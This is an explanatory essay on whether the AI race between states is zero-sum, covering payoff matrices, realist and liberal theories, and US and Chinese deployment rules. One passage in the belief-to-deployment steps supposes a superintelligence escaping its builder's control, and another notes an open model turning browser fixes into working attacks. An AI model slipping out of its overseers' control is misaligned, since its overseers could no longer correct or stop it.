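# Is AI competition between states zero-sum, and how does that belief affect deployment?

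## What does it mean to call a contest between states zero-sum?

Several states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In both countries, private companies train most of the leading models, while governments steer the companies, buy from them and restrict what they may sell. Political leaders often describe this competition as one that a single state will win and the others will lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes US President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has a reason to hurry, and hurrying may affect how carefully anyone tests an AI system before deploying it.

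Zero-sum is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. Poker is the usual example, because the players' winnings and losses add up to zero. An outcome is positive-sum when the gains exceed the losses, as when two countries trade and both end up richer, and negative-sum when the losses exceed the gains, as in a war that ruins both sides.

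Adding up gains and losses requires a common unit, and nobody has one for national security. A simpler test, which needs no such unit, is whether both sides would prefer one possible outcome to another. If they would, the contest is not zero-sum, because they have something to negotiate about.

Whether a contest is zero-sum also depends on whether states count absolute or relative gains. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units, and a new technology raises the first to 150 and the second to 130. The absolute gains, measured against where each country started, are 50 and 30. In relative terms, the first country has gained 20 and the second has lost 20. Absolute gains can be positive-sum, but relative gains always sum to zero because one country's lead is the other's lag. So "AI is zero-sum" may be a claim about AI or about what governments want, and the two claims need different evidence.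 Realism, a school of thought in international relations, holds that states must watch their relative position closely.

### Three games with a race in them

Suppose two states, A and B, can each either race, meaning develop AI as fast as possible, or restrain themselves. The numbers in the tables below show how much each state values an outcome, with A's number first. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. We can find the stable outcomes by working out A's best choice for each choice B could make, then B's best choice for each choice A could make.

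**A zero-sum game**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| A races | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 0 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by showing restraint and 0 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so the only stable outcome is that both race. Each then gets 0, the same as if neither had raced, and no treaty could make both of them better off.

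The table assumes that racing costs no money and adds no risk. If racing costs money or adds risk, the payoffs in the bottom right-hand box fall below zero for both states. Both would then prefer mutual restraint to that outcome, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

**A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

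If B shows restraint, A gets 2 by restraint and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraint and 1 by racing. Racing is again better whatever B does, and the only stable outcome is a mutual race. But this time the race leaves each state with 1 when both could have had 2. Their interests overlap, because a binding agreement would make both better off, although each would gain by breaking it.

**A trust dilemma**

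| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would have this structure. If B restrains itself, A gets 10 by restraint and 2 by racing, so A restrains itself too. If B races, A gets 0 by restraint and 1 by racing, so A races. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both states prefer the first.

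*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the same structure with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but he will chase the rabbit if he suspects that another hunter is about to.

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in how a state ranks its top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state most prefers to race while its rival holds back, whereas in the trust dilemma it most prefers that both hold back. In both, a mutual race ranks third and holding back while the rival races ranks last.

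That one change determines whether trusting B can make restraint the better choice for A. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. In the trust dilemma, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 2*p* from restraint and 2*p* + 1 from racing, so racing is better even if A is certain that B will restrain itself.

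However, the threshold is as low as one in nine only because the example assumes that restraint against a racing rival does A little harm. Suppose instead that it leaves A with −20 rather than 0, because the rival would then dominate it. A must now be more than 72% sure that B will hold back before doing so itself. This fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited does most to drive states apart. It also explains why estimates of the other side's intentions matter so much. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

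A mutual race is a stable outcome in all three tables, so an observer who sees two states racing cannot infer that the contest is zero-sum, or even that either state wants to race. The games differ in the value each state puts on mutual restraint, an outcome the observer does not see during a race.

Governments can overlook outcomes that would leave both sides better off than competing. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared three cases: Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, or both build. He conceded that in the third case Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, but he still concluded in favour of the railway. He left out a fourth case, in which neither country builds and both keep their money.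 Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

A change in governments' preferences can also turn one game into another, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction *k* of its rival's. At *k* = 0 a state cares only about absolute gain, and at *k* = 1 only about its lead. In the trust dilemma above, mutual restraint is now worth 10 − 10*k* to each state, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 2, since the rival gets nothing. Restraint remains the best reply to restraint as long as *k* is below 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at exactly 1 it is zero-sum.

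Few governments can be at *k* = 1, because a state that cared only about its lead would count shared ruin as a draw. Shared ruin is a serious possibility in much of the writing on AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state wins safely, loses safely, or is ruined along with everyone else in a catastrophe. Even if the winner takes everything in the safe cases, the contest as a whole is not zero-sum when both states would rather lose safely than be ruined, because both then prefer either safe outcome to the catastrophe.

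States may race even when none of them wants to dominate the others. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state then responds in kind, and both may finish less secure than they began. In Jervis's example, Britain needed its navy to protect its shipping, but that navy inevitably threatened every other country with a coast, trade or colonies.

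### Four decisions called "deployment"

Deployment means putting a trained AI system to use. The word covers at least four decisions, and different people make them.

Companies usually use a new model internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such systems may write the company's code or help to design its next model, often with fewer safeguards than the customer version. In the United States, the developer decides on internal deployment. Two state laws signed in late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address internal use and call for quarterly summaries of it, but Kwon and Casper find that key terms such as "extensively" are undefined and that regulators cannot independently check what companies tell them. In China, the decision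 also appears to rest initially with the company, since the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt systems that a company uses without offering them to the public.

The wording of a law on "deployment" determines whether it covers internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined.

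Public release makes a model available to anyone, either as a product or as open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone may download and run. American developers formally choose their own release dates. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the federal government may vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests for this vetting, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence.

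Practice may be stricter than the text. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. China's rules are openly compulsory. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion.

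Restricted access, in which the developer supplies a model only to chosen customers, lies between the two. The company would normally choose those customers. In July 2026, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers. This is a single trade-press report, and it fits poorly with an order that is formally voluntary. If the report is right, Washington has a say over access that the order does not give it. Chinese developers also select customers, but it is hard to establish from outside how often Beijing intervenes.

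Military use is the one decision that belongs to governments from the start. In the United States, the president and the Defense Department decide, though a company can refuse a contract or attach conditions to it. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, decides. It is unclear how free Chinese companies are to refuse.

Six American companies also signed a voluntary one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

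The payoff tables treat each state as a single player, but outside the armed forces, a company usually makes the first move, and its closest competitor may be in the same city. The company may rush a release more because of that competitor than because of Beijing or Washington.

### From belief to early deployment

Rendall and colleagues describe how countries could compete intensely to build human-level AI first because the winner might gain global dominance, and how that competition could erode safety practices. The reasoning that leads from a zero-sum view of the world to early deployment has four steps.

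1. **Power between states is zero-sum.** One state can become stronger only at the expense of the others. If states can all become more secure together, coming second in AI may be tolerable.
2. **AI decides who has power.** A lead in AI must turn into power over other states, and it must last long enough to matter.
3. **Speed therefore matters more than care.** This does not follow from the first two steps alone. Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and conclude that racing to build it would be self-defeating: a system able to overwhelm any army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.
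4. **Developers and governments therefore deploy systems early.** Here the kind of deployment matters a great deal. A government intent on winning might press for quick adoption by its armed forces and by its own companies, yet keep the same model from the public so that its rival cannot copy it.

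## Is power between states zero-sum?

Whether power is zero-sum depends on what we mean by it. If power means rank, it is zero-sum by definition, because a state can move from second place to first only if another moves down. The same is true of a state's share of anything, such as the world's armed forces, because shares always add up to 100%.

Power can also mean power over others, the ability to make another state do what it otherwise would not. This kind of power is often zero-sum. If two countries each want to be the only one with a naval base in a third, one can succeed only by keeping the other out. But two states can also gain power over each other at the same time, a point that Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, takes from the political scientist David Baldwin. For example, when two countries begin to trade heavily, each can now threaten to stop trading.

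Finally, power can mean the capacity to get things done, such as ending an epidemic or feeding a population. One state's capacity can grow without any other's shrinking. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes used more than one of these senses. In *Elements of Law*, power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". In *Leviathan*, it is a person's present means of obtaining some future good, and Read points out that this definition doesn't require anyone else to lose. Hobbes still expected people to fight wherever goods were scarce and nobody could enforce the law, but on this reading the conflict comes from those circumstances rather than from the meaning of power.

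### Parsons against Mills

The best-known argument about whether power is zero-sum was between two American sociologists, and concerned power within a single country. C. Wright Mills claimed in *The Power Elite* (1956) that real power in the United States was passing to a small, privileged and irresponsible class. Talcott Parsons objected in 1957, and developed his objection in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963). He complained that Mills treated power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by stopping another from doing the same. Parsons thought that a society has to produce power, like wealth, before anyone can divide it up.

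Parsons compared political power to bank credit. Depositors entrust their savings to a bank, the bank lends the money to firms, and the firms make investments that enlarge the economy. Similarly, citizens bind themselves to obey the law, and their government can then do things that nobody could do before. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's economic role in the 1930s. But credit collapses if depositors panic and all withdraw their savings, and Parsons thought the McCarthyite accusations of the 1950s had similarly reduced the total amount of power by destroying political trust. He treated zero-sum power as a special case. In an economy with no net new investment, one person can grow richer only at another's expense, and the same holds for power in a political system that runs purely on routine.

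Even if Parsons was right that a society's power can grow, Mills may still have been right about America, because a small group can capture all of the growth. Read cites the sociologist Michael Mann, who used Parsons's theory to explain the first states, around 3000 BC. These states could do far more than earlier societies, but Mann suspected that most of their inhabitants were worse off and could not leave. Another early critic argued in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace.

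The bank analogy is weaker between states, because no world government can hold them to their promises. States can still create power together, but its effect on others depends on what they use it on. Mann distinguished joint power over third parties from joint power over nature. An alliance strengthens its members partly by weakening an outsider, so it may be positive-sum for the members and zero-sum between the two sides. A joint campaign against a disease benefits its members without weakening an outsider.

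### The realist case

Realists accept that states can grow richer together, but they deny that this makes power positive-sum. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states. Nobody will enforce a promise or reliably rescue a state under attack, so each state has to look after itself. When a state is offered a profitable deal, it must ask which side will gain more, because the other state could later use a larger gain against it.

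John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), puts more weight on uncertainty. Every great power has some means of attacking the others, and none can be sure what the others intend. A state that is peaceful today may not stay peaceful, because, as Jervis also observes, governments cannot bind their successors. A rival's growth is therefore a threat whatever the rival now wants. Mearsheimer concludes that each state tries above all to maximise its share of world power.

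A contest for shares of power is zero-sum by definition, so the disagreement is about whether states have to compete for shares. Waltz thought states mainly wanted enough power to be safe, and that a state that grew too strong would drive others to unite against it. If some amount of power is enough, two states can both have it. Mearsheimer thought states never know how much is enough, so they take as much as they can get.

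Read traces the zero-sum view to the assumption that a state's power in peacetime is its chance of winning a future war. The two sides' chances of winning add up to one, so any improvement for one side is a loss for the other. But this makes power in general zero-sum only if the purpose of power is to win wars. Baldwin rejected that premise, arguing that military superiority can be very effective in one situation and worse than useless in another. Realists answer that a state that loses a major war may lose everything else too, so it has to give that possibility priority even in peacetime.

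### How much does a rival's gain count?

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) turned the realist argument into a formula:

utility = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number *k* measures how sensitive a state is to gaps between its gains and another state's. Suppose a deal would give A 10 and B 12. A's utility is then 10 − 2*k*, so A accepts the deal if *k* is below 5 and refuses it, giving up a gain of 10, if *k* is above 5.

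| *k* | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 100 | −190 | 212 |

The two utilities add up to 22, the total gain from the deal, in every row. When *k* is 100, however, 22 is small compared with the 200 that is subtracted from A's utility and added to B's because of the gap. As *k* grows, each state comes closer to judging an outcome only by its lead over the other. In the limit, the two states rank all outcomes in opposite orders, and the game is zero-sum.

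Grieco's *k* can be any positive number. Dividing it by 1 + *k* converts it into the *k* of the previous section, a fraction between 0 and 1. A value of 4 becomes 0.8, the point at which the trust dilemma turned into a prisoner's dilemma.

Short of the limit, the formula allows more cooperation than it first seems to. If B transfers 1 unit of its gain to A, each state gains 11, so there is no gap and both accept the deal however large *k* is. Concern about relative gains therefore leads states to change the terms of a deal before they reject it. It harms cooperation most when states cannot measure or divide the gains.

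Lieshout (1992) noted in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula also allows cooperation in some cases where Grieco's prose rules it out. Grieco writes that states refuse to cooperate when they expect their partners to gain more. But suppose one state would gain 25 and its partner 60. With *k* at 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − (0.7 × 35), or 0.5, which is still positive, so it accepts.

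Lieshout's more serious objection is that Grieco overlooked what happens if a state refuses a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. In the example above, suppose that without the deal A and B would each end up 20 worse off. A's utility from refusing is then −20 rather than 0, so A accepts the deal unless *k* exceeds 15.

Grieco held that *k*, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, stays above zero even between allies. But the formula doesn't determine whether *k* is 0.1 or 100 in a given case, and how close the relationship is to zero-sum depends almost entirely on that value.

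### Turning a lead into force

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, proposed that states care about relative gains because of their circumstances rather than their preferences. The states in his model want only to be as well off as possible and have no inherent objection to a rival being better off. They still refuse deals that favor a rival when the rival could use its lead to attack them with acceptable losses.

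Suppose A and B each start with 100, and the deal would raise A to 110 and B to 112. Suppose also that the stronger side always wins a war and takes everything, while equal sides have an even chance. Without the deal, neither attacks, because war would leave each with an average of 100 minus its losses from fighting, which is less than the 100 it already has. With the deal, B could attack and finish with 222 minus its losses from fighting, compared with 112 in peace. B therefore attacks if those losses would be less than 110. If A expects that, it turns down the deal and behaves as if its *k* were enormous. If B's losses would be more than 110, A takes its 10 and has no reason to care that B got 12.

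In this example, the two states' preferences stay the same, but their concern shifts from relative gains to absolute gains because they would now lose more by fighting. Powell's account therefore implies that each side of the debate is right under different conditions, depending on how much states would lose in a war.

Grieco replied to Powell in a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to be sensitive to relative gains. A realist could point to coercion short of war, since a richer state can outlast a poorer one in a trade dispute or buy the support of its neighbours. War may also become less costly after the deal is signed, when the gains have already changed the balance of power. Both points add cases in which a lead is dangerous, but they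 fit Powell's reasoning rather well, because the lead still matters for what the rival can do with it.

### More than two states

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose A judges the same deal, in which it gains 10 and B gains 12, only by comparing its gain with the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, A falls 2 behind and refuses. If there is also a third state, C, which gains nothing from the deal, the average gain of the others is 6, so A comes out 4 ahead and accepts.

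Refusing also becomes worse for A. B may offer the same deal to C. B then gains 12, C gains 10, and A gains nothing, which leaves A 11 behind the average of the other two. In a world of many states, a government that cares only about its relative position may have to cooperate to protect it.

According to Grieco, Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. The use of an average could have this effect because a state does not fear all others equally. During the Cold War, the United States would have taken little comfort in pulling ahead of Brazil while falling behind the Soviet Union. If one rival is much more dangerous than the rest, a world of many states may work like a world of two.

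Jervis gives another reason to doubt that having more states will help by itself. When governments expect wars to be short and decisive, they have to recruit allies before the fighting starts, and states tend to settle into two camps. Snidal's argument is therefore strongest where several states of similar strength can change partners, and weakest where two states dominate.

### When defence is easier than attack

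Even if two states compete for rank, both can become safer. According to Jervis, whether they can depends on two features of their weapons and geography.

One factor is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar of spending on attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival responds with a smaller one still, and the arms race levels off. If attack is easier, each state has to outspend the other, and in a crisis each has a reason to strike first.

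The other feature is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis compares nuclear missiles based on land with those on submarines. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so neither side can ignore how many the other builds. Missiles on submarines are of little use against other submarines. If both sides rely on them, and neither can find and destroy the other's submarines, each can build as many as it likes without weakening the other's deterrent.

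When both features are favourable, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and the security dilemma disappears. When both are unfavourable, even a state that wants only to keep what it has will behave like an aggressor. A later paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, disputes part of this with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, as Jervis would expect, but they do worst when attack has a moderate advantage rather than a very large one.

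A realist can answer that governments rarely know which of these worlds they live in. Before 1914, most European governments thought attack had the advantage and the next war would be quick, with few losses. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thinks that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than to the enemy's territory. Weapons are also hard to sort into offensive and defensive types, because an army that supports a line of forts can usually advance beyond it. A cautious government may therefore want superior strength in case it has misjudged.

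That is a good reason to take some precautions, but hardly a reason to treat every gain by a rival as an equal loss. Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to a world in which states could not tell offensive forces from defensive ones, but defence had the advantage. In such a world, a state's new weapons add more to its own security than they take from its neighbour's.

### Trade and interdependence

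Liberal theorists of international relations doubt that war should be so central to the argument. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), describe relations in which military force is of little use, such as those between trading partners or close allies. In these relations, states exercise power by giving or withholding cooperation, and a state that withholds it usually harms itself too, as when a country loses sales by ruining its best customer. But as Read notes, Keohane and Nye never say whether power is zero-sum under these conditions. Showing that states share interests does not show that they can all gain power together.

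Realists reply that dependence on others is itself a weakness. A country that cannot feed or fuel itself in wartime has a motive to seize the places that supply it. Jervis cites this motive as part of the explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Dependence is also seldom equal, and the state that needs the trade less can use it to put pressure on the other. Waltz added that in a crisis, states rewrite the rules by which everyone else operates.

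The Japanese case suggests a limit to the liberal argument but does not refute it. A state has a stake in its partner's prosperity only while it expects their trade to continue. Once it fears that its partner will cut off the trade, its dependence on that trade becomes a reason to arm or expand. Jervis remarks that this motive would vanish if some international authority could guarantee access to supplies, but none can.

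### When power behaves as zero-sum

States always compete for rank at one another's expense, but they have good reason to care about little besides rank only when four conditions hold together. First, two states or camps matter far more than the rest. Second, the leader can use its lead to conquer or coerce without more loss or expense than it will accept. Third, the weaker side can't protect itself without great effort or expense. Fourth, neither side would lose much if the other were ruined.

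Europe in 1914 came close to zero-sum competition, at least in the minds of its governments. They had formed two alliances, expected to lose little in a war, and believed that whoever attacked first would win. Heavy trade between Britain and Germany gave both countries a reason to avoid war, but did not prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union were also two dominant rivals, but once each could retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither could conquer the other without suffering unbearable losses. They kept competing for influence around the world while negotiating limits on their missiles.

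Some disputes are zero-sum for the simpler reason that there is a fixed amount of what is in dispute. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by an admirer of Powell's work, gives the example of the border dispute between India and China. If India accepts the status quo, China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. But even rivals who disagree completely about where a border should run would both rather have any given border without a war than with one.

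Whether AI meets these conditions depends mainly on whether a front-runner could turn its lead into lasting dominance.

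## Would winning at AI give one state lasting dominance?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others. People who think AI could bring one usually begin by arguing that if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the state with the best systems will improve them fastest, and a small lead may become a large one.

Nick Bostrom set out this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the outcome depended on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes decades, rivals have time to copy the front-runner, and several projects will probably complete it at about the same time. If it takes days or weeks, a rival only a few months behind may still be working on human-level AI when the front-runner has superintelligence.

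Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated research could compress about ten years of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A competitor four months behind would then be behind by as much progress as previously took forty months.

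The front-runner would still have to turn better AI into power over others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overwhelm its rivals with far better drones, or destroy a country's critical infrastructure in a single cyberattack, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also find every missile submarine or stop every missile, leaving its rivals defenceless. A state could also gain power economically, because software that does skilled work turns spending on chips into labour, so its economy could outgrow its rivals' without a larger population.

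Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had much more modern weapons than the Iraqi army and beat it in about a hundred hours of ground fighting.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that AI capability doubles every *d* months and that the laggard is now where the front-runner was *L* months ago. The front-runner has doubled its capability *L*/*d* times since then, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

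| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.6 | 4 | 256 |

The same lag in months can therefore mean a small lead or a very large one. Suppose that capability doubles every four months until AI takes over the research, and every month afterward. When the front-runner reaches this point, a laggard four months behind has half its capability. Over the next four months, the front-runner doubles four times and the laggard once, so the lead grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. The lead stops growing when the laggard's own AI takes over its research, but it is now eight times as large even though the laggard has stayed four months behind throughout.

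This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the laggard gets no faster at copying. If it steals the front-runner's methods and cuts its lag to one month, the lead falls to a factor of 2. The second is that the doublings continue. If progress levels off, the laggard reaches the same level four months later and the lead disappears, so the front-runner has to use its lead before then. The third is that the front-runner doesn't hold the laggard back. If it uses its lead to cripple the laggard's project, the lag grows, and a temporary lead may become permanent.

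Whether AI capability doubles depends on how it is measured. Measured capability is a score on a set of tests, and the choice of scale is partly a convention. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and since September 2024 the best score on it has risen steadily by 14 points a year rather than doubling at regular intervals. The length of task that an AI can complete might double over the same period, but a state whose AI completes tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as powerful.

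Several things have to happen before an AI's high test scores give a state more power. The AI has to do useful work outside the test. The state needs enough chips to run many copies of it, so a country with a slightly worse model and many more chips may get more work done. And somebody has to act on the results. James Fearon, a political scientist, makes this last point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Even if an AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, Fearon writes, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and teach an army to use the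 drones.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, had lagged by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

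Part of this spread comes from different ways of measuring the lag. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, but the frontier rises about 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to rise that far. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The figures differ because developers release models at intervals, while measuring a lag in months assumes smooth progress. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it ahead of GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. One could reasonably call it either five or eight months behind, and the margins of error on these scores are wider than the differences between them. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*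 suggests avoiding the problem of release timing by fitting a smooth trend to each side's models and comparing the trends.

Some estimates lie outside this range. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a small difference in score can take a long time to make up, and Epoch's 8-point gap is itself only about 5% of the frontier score. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on the private tests. That figure may be too high, because the outside companies that run open models for these tests sometimes run them badly.

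The lag between closed and open-weight models matters more directly for cyber operations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Yet this model, which anyone can download, could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The leader in cyber capability therefore seems to have a head start of some months rather than a monopoly, and it has to spend part of that time repairing its own systems.

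These estimates mostly compare released models. If an American company uses a much better model internally for its research, the true lag is longer than the public one, and the feedback from AI to AI research would begin in those internal models. So far, the public figures don't show the front-runners pulling away. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a change well within the uncertainty about how to measure the lag.

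Theft may also keep the lag short. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, thinks the leading companies are far from able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, held back mainly by a lack of computing power, which American controls on chip exports are meant to cause.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

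In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or computers, shift power towards the countries that spread them most widely, not necessarily those that develop them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, and Britain was still the leading industrial power. In Ding's account, the United States overtook both because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who brought new machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms used computers across more of the economy.

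If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in the best model is worth little by itself. The gains would come over decades and depend on training, management and infrastructure. Both countries could gain at once, although one might gain more. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who cite Ding's work in their paper for Kreps and colleagues, expect AGI to spread through many sectors, as electricity did. They also expect the major powers to reach each milestone so close together that none could reshape the international order before the others caught up.

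Someone who expects superintelligence soon can object that Ding's cases are poor comparisons for AI. Electricity couldn't train the engineers who installed it, whereas an AI that does the work of engineers and managers might remove the skills shortage that slowed earlier technologies. This is a good objection for work done on a computer, but it is weaker for factories, power stations and armies, where construction, politics and organisation cause the delays. A front-runner might also need only one or two military applications, which it could use long before the rest of its economy had changed.

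### What the nuclear monopoly did and didn't bring

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

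The monopoly failed to bring dominance partly because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army in Europe was very large. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war to preserve their lead. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. The United States never did so, and its monopoly ended four years after Hiroshima.

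The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might help design its successor faster. A government might also be more willing to use an AI lead than an atomic one if it could disable a rival's weapons without killing millions of people. Even so, the atomic case shows that a large technical lead can end without producing dominance, because a state must also be willing to use it before others catch up.

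Today's rivals already have nuclear weapons, which makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A military lead that could not overcome that protection would not meet Powell's condition that the stronger side be able to attack with acceptable losses.

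According to Fearon, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack. He thinks both unlikely:

- **A disarming first strike.** The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not reliably calculate the chance of success. The defender could make it harder still by adding decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks.
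- **A near-perfect defence.** The defender would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, among large numbers of decoys. Even then, the other side could smuggle bombs into its cities or place them near its ports.

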